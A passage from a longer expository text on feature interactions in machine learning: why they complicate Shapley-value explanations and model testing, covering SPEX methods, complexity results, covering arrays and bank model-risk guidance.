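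A Shapley value can be zero in an additive model too. If a linear model adds points for income, income has a Shapley value of zero for an applicant with exactly the mean income, even though a higher income would raise the score. A reader can still recover the effect by comparing two applicants, because the difference between their Shapley values for income is the difference that income makes to the score. When variables interact, this comparison no longer works. In the small example, when x₂ is 0, x₁ has a Shapley value of 0 at both x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1, although the output falls by 1 between them.

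The odd-number rule for thirty switches is an extreme case. When the switches are fair and independent, the average output stays at ½ until all thirty are known, so a switch changes the average only if it is the last to become known. If the output is 1, every switch gets a Shapley value of ½ divided by 30, or about 0.017. Flipping any one switch reverses the output, but a reader could take these small values, though correct, to mean that each switch hardly matters.

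### Reporting the interactions as well

One fix is to report interactions separately. For two features, the interaction is the joint value minus each feature's separate contribution. Here that is −0.5 − 0.5 − 0 = −1. Shapley interaction indices extend this calculation to models with more features.

Several versions exist, and *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives their formulas. The original version leaves the Shapley values of single features unchanged, so in the example it gives 0 for x₁, −0.5 for x₂ and −1 for the pair. These add up to −1.5, not the −0.5 that needs explaining. Two later versions, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap, give 0.5, 0 and −1 when limited to pairs, which add up to −0.5. A reader can see from these values that x₁ raises the prediction on average, but that its combination with x₂ lowers it by more.

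An index limited to pairs has the same problem with interactions among three variables. The Shapley–Taylor index divides a triple interaction equally among the three pairs it contains. If a pair has an interaction of 1 and belongs to a triple with an interaction of −3, the pair's score is zero. Including triples avoids this but makes the explanation much longer.

| Features | Shapley values | Up to pairs | Up to triples | All orders |
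|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 36 | 92 | 255 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,350 | 1,048,575 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500,500 | 166,667,500 | about 10³⁰¹ |

Explaining a single prediction requires these numbers, and the next applicant's prediction requires a new set. Many of the numbers may be zero or negligible, but the analyst has to find out which.

### What an exact answer costs

The simplest way to compute Shapley values exactly is to run the model on every coalition. The analyst fills in the features outside the coalition with values from a set of background rows. With p features and B background rows, this takes 2ᵖ × B runs.

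| Features | Background rows | Model runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | about 105 million |
| 20 | 200 | about 210 million |
| 21 | 100 | about 210 million |
| 40 | 100 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |

Adding one feature doubles the number of model runs, as does doubling the number of background rows. With 100 rows and a million runs per second, the calculation takes less than two minutes for 20 features and about three and a half years for 40. The same runs are enough to compute every interaction index, so including interactions makes the result longer but requires no more runs.

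The formula does not include the size of the training set, so explaining a model trained on a million borrowers takes exactly as many runs as explaining one trained on a thousand. A random sample of borrowers is usually enough for the background rows. Using all million instead of 100 would multiply the number of runs by only 10,000, about as much as adding 13 features.

Analysts also save time by sampling some of the orders in which features can be added, though how well this works depends on the interactions. In an additive model, a feature causes the same change whenever it is added, so a single order gives the exact answer. With 20 features, that takes 21 coalitions instead of 1,048,576. If the model has only pairwise interactions, one order and its reverse are enough, which takes 40 coalitions. Each member of a pair comes second in exactly one of the two orders, so it receives half of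 the interaction, which is its correct share. Two orders are not enough when three features interact, because the middle feature never comes last and so receives none of the three-way interaction. The analyst therefore has to know beforehand that the model has no interactions among three or more features.

### Questions that are easy for one model and hard for another

Complexity theory studies how quickly the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A method counts as fast if it takes polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea to compare three types of model whose features and output are all yes-or-no. A perceptron adds up weights and compares the total with a threshold. A decision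 diagram is like a decision tree, except that separate branches can merge again. A multilayer network passes weighted sums through several layers.

They analyse four questions, which a refused loan applicant might put as follows:

| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few of my facts would have to change for approval? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
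| Do these particular facts guarantee refusal, whatever the others are? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| How few facts are enough to guarantee refusal? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If only some facts are fixed, how many combinations of the others lead to approval? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

No one knows a fast method for any problem marked "complete", and most researchers believe none exists. They also believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, and #P-complete counting problems are harder still.

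The first question shows how interactions can make an explanation harder to compute. Suppose an applicant is four points short of a perceptron's threshold, and changing each of four facts would add 3, 2, 2 and 1 points. If we make the largest changes first, two changes add 5 points, which is enough. We don't need to search through combinations, because each change adds the same number of points whatever else changes. In a multilayer network, the effect of one change can depend on the others, so the best pair may include neither of the two best single changes.

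But decision diagrams also contain interactions, and the same question is quick to answer for them. The method starts at the end points and works backwards, calculating for each node the fewest changes that would lead from there to approval. Each calculation uses only the results for the nodes directly below. The odd-number rule for thirty switches would have more than a billion leaves as a decision tree, but it fits into a diagram with 59 decision nodes. The first switch has one node, and each later switch has two, which record whether the count so far is odd or even. Three of the four questions about this rule are therefore easy to answer, even though it is an interaction of order thirty.

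The third question, how to find the smallest set of facts that guarantees the output, is hard to answer for decision diagrams, and Barceló and colleagues prove that it is hard even for ordinary decision trees. The facts checked along a path through a tree guarantee the output, but some may be unnecessary. For example, a tree may refuse someone after checking that their income is low and their debts are high. If another branch refuses people with high incomes and high debts, then high debts alone were enough. Finding the smallest set can require comparing many branches. For a perceptron, the analyst only has to rank the facts by how strongly they favour the decision and take them from the top until they guarantee it.

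Counting the combinations of inputs that lead to approval is hard even for a perceptron, whose score has no interactions, and this is evidence against a simple version of the thesis. The difficulty comes from the threshold. The analyst has to count the selections of weights that add up to enough points, and many different selections can come close to the threshold. The problem is still easier for a perceptron than for a network. For a perceptron, the count can be computed quickly when the weights are small whole numbers and approximated quickly for any weights, but under standard assumptions neither is true of networks.

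Barceló and colleagues also find that depth makes the first question harder. Within a restricted type of network, those with 36 layers are harder to explain than those with six, if a seemingly standard but unproven assumption about complexity classes holds.

*Even-if Explanations* (2024) finds the same pattern when the question is how many facts could change without altering the decision. Computing the answer is fast for perceptrons and decision diagrams, and harder for multilayer networks. But a simple model can lose its advantage if the explanation must be limited to realistic cases. The bank might train a network to recognise and exclude implausible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of employment. *Hard to Explain* (2024) proves that, for a broad class of questions, explaining a perceptron or a decision diagram then becomes as hard as explaining a multilayer network.

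These results all concern the worst case. A particular network may compute something simple, and a question with no fast general method may be easy to answer for a model with eight features. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their measure captures human understanding, and an answer that is quick to compute can still be hard for a person to understand. For example, a computer can quickly find the smallest change that would get an email past Burrell's spam filter, but the answer may be a list of eighty words.

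### When Shapley values are hard to compute

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) examines which models allow exact Shapley values to be computed quickly. It proves that when the features are independent, computing Shapley values is essentially as hard as computing the model's average output.

The proof gives a method. A Shapley value weights coalitions only by their size, so the analyst needs the total for all coalitions of each size, not the value of each coalition. Let vₖ be the total for coalitions of size k among n features. Now suppose that each feature matches the applicant's value with probability p, and raise that probability to (p + z)/(1 + z) for some positive number z. The model's new average output, E_z, satisfies

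v₀ + z·v₁ + z²·v₂ + … + zⁿ·vₙ = (1 + z)ⁿ · E_z

Each choice of z gives one equation, and n + 1 choices are enough to solve for all the totals. With 40 features, this means computing 80 averages for each Shapley value, or 3,200 in all, instead of evaluating about 1.1 × 10¹² coalitions. This saves computation only if each average is easy to compute, which depends on the type of model.

| Fast with independent features | Hard even with independent features |
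|---|---|
| Linear regression | Logistic regression, for probabilities |
| Decision trees | Naive Bayes, for probabilities |
| Random forests and boosted trees | Neural networks with sigmoid (S-shaped) units |
| Factorisation machines (linear models with added interaction terms) | Logical formulas in general |

The average output of a tree is the value at each leaf times the probability of reaching it, added up over the leaves. For a forest or a set of boosted trees, the analyst averages or adds the results for the separate trees. This works even when variables interact within the trees. Some questions about an ensemble can't be answered by combining results from separate trees, though. The smallest change that reverses a decision can't be found this way, because a change that raises the output of one tree may lower that of another.

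Logistic regression is surprisingly hard to explain in probabilities, though it is easy in log-odds. In log-odds, each variable's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the mean. For probabilities, Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing exact Shapley values is #P-hard (at least as hard as any #P counting problem). With large weights, the conversion from log-odds to probabilities works almost like a threshold, so averaging the probabilities is much like the perceptron's counting problem. A bank can avoid this difficulty by explaining the log-odds.

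Correlation between features can also make the calculation hard, even when the model has no interactions. Van den Broeck and colleagues consider a model that outputs the value of one feature and ignores the rest. If the features depend on one another as they do in a naive Bayes model, even deciding whether a Shapley value exceeds a given number is NP-hard. These Shapley values use conditional averages, so the ignored features get some of the credit, as postcode did in the earlier loan example. With marginal averages, no calculation is needed because the single relevant feature gets all the credit.

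The number of rows affects how hard Shapley values are to compute when the analyst uses the training table itself as the distribution of the features. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing exact Shapley values is then #P-hard in the size of the table, even for models that use only one feature. But the work becomes unmanageable only if the number of features grows along with the number of rows. With eight features, there are only 256 coalitions, and each takes one pass through the table, so the work grows in proportion to the number of rows.

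These results affect TreeSHAP, a popular, fast algorithm for tree-based models that Lundberg and colleagues published in 2020. Van den Broeck and colleagues give an example in which the published algorithm returns the wrong answer, and they prove that the problem it was meant to solve is #P-hard. The fast method for trees is exact only if the analyst treats the features as independent.

The computation needed to explain a prediction depends on the model's structure as well as the number of features. With 40 features, checking every combination is impractical for any model. An analyst can still compute exact Shapley values quickly for boosted trees, but may not be able to for logistic probabilities. The computation is fast when the model's structure lets the analyst combine partial results instead of checking every combination. Interactions often prevent this, and thresholds and correlated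 features can too.

### Searching for a few strong interactions

Few of these shortcuts apply to language models, which also have long inputs. Kang and colleagues note that existing methods for computing interaction indices handle only about 20 features. Their method, SPEX (Spectral Explainer), handles about 1,000 by assuming that only a few interactions matter and that each involves only a few features.

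The features here are usually words. To test their effect, SPEX masks some of them, runs the model and records a number, such as the score for a positive film review. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words separately give positive scores to "never" and "fails". SPEX attributes the positive effect to the pair, which forms a double negative.

SPEX describes the output as a sum of odd–even rules, one for each possible set of words. Each rule adds a certain amount if an even number of its words are present and subtracts it if the number is odd. The 2ⁿ rules for n words can reproduce any function of those words exactly. If most of the amounts are close to zero, a short list of rules is enough to approximate the output.

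To find that list, SPEX chooses the masks so that the rules fall into groups, most of which contain at most one rule with a large amount. It then repeats the tests with certain words switched between masked and unmasked. A rule's contribution changes sign if the switch affects an odd number of its words, so the pattern of signs identifies the words in the rule. SPEX decodes this pattern using an error-correcting code from digital communications. It then subtracts the rules it has found and searches again for weaker ones.

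In the main experiments, this took 21,504 model runs for inputs of 12 to 36 features and 43,008 for inputs of 974 to 1,992. Listing only the pairs among 1,000 words would produce 499,500 candidates.

Kang and colleagues tested how well the rules predicted a model's output on 10,000 new random masks per input. Their score, faithfulness, is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average output. The tests used film reviews, questions that require combining information from several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA), and questions that require counting or arithmetic on a paragraph (DROP). They used two small models, DistilBERT for the reviews and a three-billion-parameter Llama model for the questions.

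| Input | SPEX | Best additive method | Best method that lists all interactions up to some order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Reviews, 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 | too slow |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | too slow |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | too slow |
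| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | too slow |

SPEX did better than the additive methods on every group of inputs, though sometimes only slightly. On medium-length HotpotQA questions, a method that listed every interaction up to order three did better than SPEX. A score of 0.48 also means that the rules leave more than half of the variance in the model's output unexplained.

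Shapley values scored 0.62 on the shortest reviews and −17.31 on the longest, where guessing the average every time would have done far better. The comparison is a little unfair, because Shapley values are designed to add up to one prediction, not to forecast what happens when words are removed. But anyone who uses them that way can be badly misled.

For the longest reviews, SPEX used an average of 82 rules, fewer than the number of words. The model may rely on few interactions even in long texts. But SPEX may also have found fewer of them, since it used 370 rules on the shortest reviews and its faithfulness fell steadily as the reviews grew longer.

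Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate a mistake by GPT-4o mini. They altered the trolley problem, a well-known moral puzzle, so that the trolley was heading away from the five people on the track. They asked whether it was true that "you should not pull the lever", adding that pulling it might cause physical strain. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a harmful interaction among four words: both uses of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". This suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

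A Llama model answered a puzzle correctly only 11.8% of the time. Shapley values were positive for many words near the end, whereas SPEX found that many words in the last sentence, about not having stretched, had a negative effect. When the researchers deleted that sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8%. This is better evidence than a faithfulness score because it tests the explanation by changing the input in a meaningful way.

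### Using small interactions to find larger ones

Running a large model tens of thousands of times takes a lot of compute. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs about tenfold by relying on a further regularity, that when three words interact strongly, pairs of those words usually do too. Butler and colleagues took the strongest interactions in 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, removed one feature at a time from each interaction, and checked whether the smaller set was also among the strongest. On average, it was more than 80% of the time.

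ProxySPEX uses this regularity by training boosted trees to predict the language model's output from the masks. Trees are good at finding such interactions because they can split on one word and then refine the result with another. ProxySPEX then converts the trees into odd–even rules and keeps the strongest. About 200 rules were enough to preserve nearly all of the trees' accuracy on reviews and captioned images.

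The researchers tested ProxySPEX on reviews and paragraphs of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA questions with 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with 60 to 85 features. It was roughly 15% to 25% more faithful than an additive approximation. With the same limited number of runs, the original SPEX often did worse than the additive approximation. ProxySPEX reduced total time about threefold for the reviews and fivefold for the images, which was less than it reduced the number of runs, because training the trees also takes time.

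In one experiment, Butler and colleagues treated an image classifier's 50,000 training images, rather than words, as the features. Masking an image meant training the classifier without it. They used results from 300,000 classifiers that other researchers had trained, each on a random half of the images. ProxySPEX found near-duplicate images that added little to one another, and images that helped more together than separately. Here the interacting variables are the rows of the dataset, and 50,000 rows form about 1.25 billion pairs.

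Both methods can fail if the interactions lack the expected structure. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail when many interactions matter. It also has trouble with high-order interactions. The odd–even rule for thirty switches is a single interaction, so it couldn't be sparser, but it involves all thirty switches, and with the settings used in the experiments, SPEX can decode sets of only about five features.

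Another weakness of ProxySPEX is that it relies on smaller interactions to find larger ones. Butler and colleagues built an artificial function from ten interactions of five features each, with no main effects or smaller interactions, and the boosted trees performed poorly on it. Their evidence that large interactions in real models are accompanied by smaller ones comes only from inputs for which SPEX had already reached a faithfulness of 0.9, so the pattern may not hold where SPEX fails.

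A low faithfulness score on new masks is a sign that the explanation is missing something, but even an explanation with a high score may be too hard for people to use. Both groups of researchers point out that people take a long time to interpret interactions, and a list of 200 rules, many involving several words, is long for an explanation of one decision.

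## Validating a model: average accuracy and untested combinations

A bank that can't explain its model's predictions can still compare them with what borrowers went on to do. This gives a good estimate of how often the model is right overall, but it is a poor test of the model on a particular combination of features, because the bank may have no borrowers with that combination.

### Average accuracy

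Suppose the bank tries the model on 10,000 borrowers who were not in the training data, and the model predicts 90% of the outcomes correctly. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000) ≈ 0.006

so the true accuracy is probably within about 0.6 percentage points of 90%. Only the accuracy and the number of test rows appear in the formula. The margin is the same for a model with 5 features as for one with 5,000, and the same for an additive model as for one full of high-order interactions. The number of training rows makes no difference either. Anyone who knows which predictions were right can calculate the margin without looking inside the model, so interactions don't make average accuracy any harder to check. For this part of validation, the thesis is false.

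The calculation assumes that the test rows are independent. Suppose they come from 100 branches with 100 borrowers each, and errors within a branch have a correlation of 0.05, perhaps because a local factory closed. The variance of the estimate is then 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95 times as large, and the margin grows to about 1.4 points.

The rows must also come from the population the bank will use the model on. This is especially hard for lenders, because they learn whether someone repays only if they made the loan. A test on past borrowers gives little evidence of how well the model predicts repayment for the kinds of applicant the bank used to refuse.

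Finally, the bank must not have used the same test rows to choose the model. If it tries 100 models that are all truly 90% accurate, and their errors are unrelated, the best of them will score about 90.75% by luck. A single model with the same true accuracy would rarely score that high.

Even when these conditions hold, the margin applies only to the average. To check a narrower group, the bank can use only the test rows in that group. If each yes-or-no feature divides the borrowers in half, independently of the others, the rows soon run out:

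| Features that define the group | Test rows in the group | Margin at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 0.6 points |
| 3 | 1,250 | 1.7 points |
| 6 | about 156 | 4.7 points |
| 10 | about 10 | about 19 points |

A margin of 4.7 points may be good enough for one group the bank has reason to worry about. But with 20 features, there are about 2.5 million groups defined by six of them. If the bank checked them all, roughly 60,000 would look significantly worse than average by chance.

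### Combinations without data

Twenty yes-or-no features have 1,048,576 possible combinations, so a million rows average slightly less than one row per combination. Even if every combination were equally likely, about 39% would be missing from the data by chance. Real features are rarely so balanced. If each feature is present in only 10% of borrowers, independently of the others, 12% of rows have none of the 20. A million rows then contain only about 30,000 different combinations, or 3% of the total, and ten million rows contain about 78,000, or 7%.

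These gaps hardly affect average accuracy, because the missing combinations are rare. In this example, about 1.3% of new borrowers would have a combination that does not occur in the million rows. Getting all of them wrong instead of right would lower the model's accuracy by only about 1.3 points. The bank could estimate accuracy for these borrowers as a group, using the roughly 135 of them among the 10,000 test rows, but it could not check most of their combinations individually. A lender may accept that, but the maker of a medical device has to worry about even one dangerous combination of settings, however rare.

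The main difficulty in checking untested combinations is knowing what the model's outputs should be. At a million runs per second, a computer can list the outputs for all 1,048,576 combinations of 20 yes-or-no features in about a second, though 40 features would take nearly 13 days. Checking those outputs requires a source of correct answers, which software testers call a test oracle. An ordinary program's specification often defines the correct result even for a case that has never arisen, but no specification can establish whether an applicant with a new combination of features would repay a loan.

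### Inferring what nobody has tested

If a model with 20 yes-or-no features is additive, a tester can work out its output for every combination from 21 runs, one with every feature off and 20 with a single feature on. Suppose the output is 10 with every feature off, 7 with only high debts, and 12 with only home ownership. The output for a homeowner with high debts must then be 10 − 3 + 2 = 9.

Interactions take away this shortcut. A tester who assumed that the earlier function f = 10 + 4x₁ + 2x₂ + 6x₁x₂ was additive would be wrong by 6 about anyone with both features. If the tester knows the highest order of interaction in the model, a limited number of runs is still enough:

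| Highest order of interaction | Runs that determine all 1,048,576 outputs |
|---|---|
| 1 (additive) | 21 |
| 2 | 211 |
| 3 | 1,351 |
| 6 | 60,460 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 |

These numbers don't depend on how many rows the bank used for training, so this part of validation fits the thesis better. But the tester has to know the model's highest order of interaction beforehand. An additive model limits that order by design, which a neural network usually doesn't.

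The same reasoning applies to a model's errors if the real process is also additive, on the same scale as the model. The error for a combination, meaning the model's output minus the correct output, is then additive too, so 21 well-measured combinations would reveal the error for all the others. If only the model is additive, they would not. The model might be right about self-employed people with low debts and about employees with high debts, yet wrong about self-employed people with high debts, because self-employment and high debts together raise the real risk by more than the sum of their separate effects.

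A bank that uses an additive model can predict with certainty what the model will output for an untested combination of inputs, but not whether that output will be correct, because the real process may contain interactions that the model leaves out. To judge correctness, the bank also needs to estimate those interactions, which takes many more rows of data than estimating main effects.

### Covering arrays

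Software testers have long faced programs with too many combinations of settings to try. One of their methods, combinatorial testing, relies on the assumption that a failure usually depends on only a few settings at once. The tester builds a covering array, a list of tests in which every combination of values of any t settings appears at least once. For three switches and t = 2, four tests are enough:

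| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Any two columns contain 00, 01, 10 and 11. There are 12 such pairs of values to cover, and each test covers three.

The saving grows quickly with the number of settings. A tutorial from SBA Research (2019) uses the example of ten effects that can each be on or off. Trying every combination would take 1,024 tests. There are 120 ways to choose three effects, and each trio has eight possible settings, which makes 960 three-way settings. Each test covers 120 of them, one for each trio, so an array needs at least eight tests to cover them all. The tutorial's array has 13.

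Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, consider a device with 20 inputs that can each take ten values, which gives 10²⁰ combinations. Their reasoning leads to the following minimum numbers of tests:

| Inputs considered together | Settings to cover | Tests in the best case |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19,000 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,140,000 | 1,000 |
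| 4 | 48,450,000 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 1,550,400,000 | 100,000 |
| 6 | 38,760,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Real arrays need more tests than the minimum because some settings appear more than once. One tool covered all the pairs with 180 tests, and Kuhn and colleagues expect that covering all groups of four might take about 20,000. The minimum grows tenfold with each increase in the order of the interactions, meaning the number of variables in each group. The size of an array grows only with the logarithm of the total number of variables, so the order of the interactions affects the number of tests much more.

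A covering array can miss interactions that involve more variables than its order. The four tests in the small array above all have an even number of switches on, so a tester would see the odd-number rule output 0 every time, even though it outputs 1 for each of the four combinations that the array leaves out.

### How many conditions trigger a software failure

Whether testers can stop at a low order therefore depends on how many conditions must hold together to cause a failure. Kuhn and colleagues count these conditions. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes, the count is two.

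In a review of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices, 109 had reports detailed enough to identify the conditions that caused the failure. Testing all pairs of settings would have caught 97% of these flaws. Only three needed more than two conditions, and the most complex needed four. In a study of an early Mozilla browser and Apache web server, one or two conditions were enough to cause more than 70% of documented failures, and none needed more than six. For the web server alone, LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that a single value, such as an overlong file name, caused about 40% of failures, pairs caused another 30%, and three or fewer values accounted for almost 90%.

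Kuhn and colleagues also examined 329 error reports from a large scientific data system that NASA was still developing. Again, no failure needed more than six conditions. The data did not clearly show that failures in finished products involve rarer combinations than failures in software under development, which they had expected because testing should have removed the easier failures to find.

Kuhn's employer, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has since collected more cases. NIST's *Our Research Program* describes thousands of failure reports in which all or nearly all failures involve no more than six variables.

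These studies are good evidence for testing more than one setting at a time, but weaker evidence that failures never involve more than six, because failures that depend on more settings are rarer and so less likely to be reported. If every setting is equally likely to be on or off, a failure that needs six particular values occurs in one case out of 64, while one that needs 20 occurs in about one in a million. *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved in Failures* (Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff, 2016) also finds that "Mandelbugs", which have indirect triggers that are hard to identify, tend to involve more factors than other bugs.

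Low-order testing can also miss many bugs. In the planning software of NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, testing all pairs found more than 80% of two kinds of bug but only about half of the bugs in the engine and the interface. Kuhn and colleagues say their approach may work less well when failures depend on the order of events. Testers also have to divide continuous inputs into classes and assume that the values in each class will behave alike.

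### Measuring coverage for a learned model

Researchers have carried these ideas over to machine learning by treating features as the settings and rows of data as the tests. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines the coverage of a dataset as

coverage = (t-way combinations of values that occur in the data) / (t-way combinations that are possible)

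Take again the million rows with 20 independent features, each present in 10% of borrowers. Their coverage depends heavily on t:

| Features considered together | Possible combinations | Share that occurs in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9,120 | 100% |
| 6 | 2,480,640 | 99.4% |
| 10 | 189,190,144 | about 73% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 3% |

If the features affect repayment only three at a time, the dataset contains every relevant case, even though it lacks 97% of complete combinations. If they act ten at a time, it lacks more than a quarter of the relevant cases. To tell whether it has enough data to test a model, a bank needs to know how many features interact at once as well as how many rows it has.

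A related measure, set-difference coverage, is the share of t-way combinations in the test data that do not occur in the training data. It is 0 if the training data contain them all and 1 if they contain none. Suppose the training data consist of the rows (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), and the only test row is (1, 1, 0). Each single value in the test row also occurs in training, so the measure is 0 for t = 1. But none of its pairs does, so the measure is 1 for t = 2. A bank that checked only the range of each feature would find nothing unusual about the new applicant. Unlike the simpler measure, set-difference coverage doesn't require a list of every possible combination, many of which may never arise in practice.

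Some evidence links coverage to performance. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites earlier work in which a dataset with greater coverage produced a better model. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) uses coverage to predict where a classifier will make errors. As its title indicates, these predictions improve with metric learning, which builds a new representation of the data in which similar cases lie close together. A likely drawback is that a bank would find an uncovered combination of learned quantities harder to interpret than, say, a shortage of self-employed homeowners.

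*Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* notes that the analyst has to divide continuous features into a finite number of values, and the choice strongly affects the result. With eight features and two bands for each, there are 112 pairs of values to cover, and a thousand borrowers could easily include them all. With 50 bands for each, there are 70,000 pairs, and the same borrowers could cover at most 40% of them. Wide bands make coverage look better but hide any changes in the model's behaviour within a band.

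### Why learned models may fail differently

Combinatorial testing works for ordinary software partly because programmers state conditions explicitly and rarely write a branch that depends on fifteen of them at once. Nothing similar limits interactions in a neural network, where training adjusts many weights together and every feature can affect every output.

A model can have failures that depend on many variables at once even if its score has no interactions. Suppose a lender's model simply adds up an applicant's favourable facts, out of a possible 20, and approves anyone with at least 17. If most applicants with that many favourable facts are fraudsters with invented records, the model approves a group it should reject. This failure occurs only when at least 17 conditions hold at once, which is true of 1,351 of the 1,048,576 possible combinations, or about one in 776. A suite of a few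 hundred tests could well include none of them, even if it covered every combination of values for any six facts.

It is also harder to tell whether a loan model's output is correct. NIST advises that a tester can be confident in a program's behaviour for the input combinations contained in passing tests, but one passing test of a loan model proves much less. If the model gives an applicant a 90% chance of repaying and the applicant repays, the true chance could still have been 90% or 50%. To check the figure to within ten points, the bank would need about 35 borrowers with the same features, and many tests in a covering array would describe people unlike any the bank has encountered.

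Main effects and pairwise interactions explained most of the variance in the real models that Ferrere and colleagues tested, which gives some reason for optimism. But rare combinations add little to the variance, even though they are the cases testers need to find.

Some researchers instead count combinations of activity among the units in a neural network's hidden layers. This avoids having to choose bands for the inputs, but others have criticised the use of coverage for deep learning. The method also raises a new form of the oracle problem, since nobody knows which combinations of internal activity are correct.

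### What bank supervisors ask for

Banks in several countries have to take account of official guidance on testing their models. In the United States, the best-known document was SR 11-7, a 2011 letter. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced it on 17 April 2026, and two other federal agencies issued the same text. The new guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards.

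The new guidance says that more complex models carry more inherent risk and should be tested more rigorously. It lists input quality and "data constraints" as separate sources of risk. It does not define complexity, and it mentions interactions only between whole models, such as when several depend on the same data.

Its advice on validation matches the two problems described above fairly well. "Outcomes analysis" compares a model's outputs with real results, which is how a bank checks average accuracy. Assessing "conceptual soundness" means examining the model's design, which can give the bank reason to trust outputs it has not tested. When it is impractical to evaluate the theory behind a model, the guidance suggests measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models. Comparisons provide weaker support, because two models trained on the same borrowers lack data on the same combinations.

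The guidance covers conventional machine learning but excludes generative AI and AI agents. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the national bank regulator, the OCC, says the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, including these newer systems.

Canada's financial regulator, OSFI, takes a similar approach. In *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, OSFI tells institutions to rate each model's risk. The rating factors include complexity or level of autonomy, and the reliability of data inputs. The guideline describes a model component that "identifies relationships between inputs", but it doesn't connect those relationships with complexity.

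The UK guidance, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), in effect since May 2024, comes closest to describing opacity. The regulator expects more risk from complex models that are hard to explain in non-technical terms, or whose output is hard to anticipate from the input. Unlike its American and Canadian counterparts, it considers the nature and quality of the data when assessing complexity.

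Seven respondents to the consultation complained that the draft involved too many factors, particularly for defining complexity. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS6/23* (2023) requires banks to use at least one measure of complexity but allows them to decide which factors are relevant. A bank could therefore measure interaction strength or count features. None of the three regulators defines complexity by the number of inputs, the order of their interactions or the number of training rows.

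The UK principles address untested cases by telling banks to record each model's "operating boundaries", meaning the range of the data used to estimate its parameters, including how the variables vary together. Banks should assume that risk increases outside these boundaries. But the principles describe joint variation using variances and covariances, and a covariance involves only two variables. Suppose one dataset contains equal numbers of the four rows in the small covering array, and another contains equal numbers of all eight combinations. Both have the same ranges, variances and covariances, so a bank that checked only these would not notice that the first dataset lacks half of the combinations.

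## Building a model with fewer or simpler interactions

A bank that finds its model hard to inspect, explain or test can build another with fewer interactions, or with interactions that are easier to read. The restrictions range from removing features to fixing only the direction of their effects, and any of them may reduce the model's accuracy.

### Restricting the model

Removing a feature is the most drastic step, because it also removes every interaction that involves the feature. If the bank cuts its eight features to five, the number of possible pairs falls from 28 to 10. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (Schneider, Bischl and Thomas, 2023) describes two ways to choose which features to keep. A wrapper trains the model on different subsets of the features and compares the results. With 20 features there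 are more than a million subsets, so it can try only some of them. A filter scores each feature with a statistic, such as how much the feature reduces uncertainty about the outcome. Filters are fast, but they can discard features that matter only in combination. In the earlier exactly-one rule, neither variable alone gives any information about the output, so a filter would drop both.

The bank can instead keep all its features and limit the order of their interactions, which is easy with boosted trees. A tree with one split uses one feature, so a sum of such trees is additive. A tree of depth two can use three features, for example by splitting on income, then on age if income is low and on debts if it is high. But each path tests at most two features, so the tree contains no three-way interaction. Trees of depth d allow interactions of at most d features. Adding trees doesn't raise this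 limit, though it can bring in more pairs. A hundred trees of depth two have up to 300 splits and could use all 28 of the bank's pairs.

A modeler can restrict interactions more selectively by naming the features that may interact. The bank might let income interact with debts, and age with years of employment, and forbid everything else. Schneider and colleagues group the features that may interact with each other. If income may interact with debts, and debts with age, they also let income interact with age, since a three-way interaction would need all three pairs. The groups therefore have to be small to limit the number of interactions. Seven permitted pairs that link eight features in a chain put all eight in one group, which allows every possible interaction. Two separate groups of four allow only 12 pairs, eight triples and two four-way interactions.

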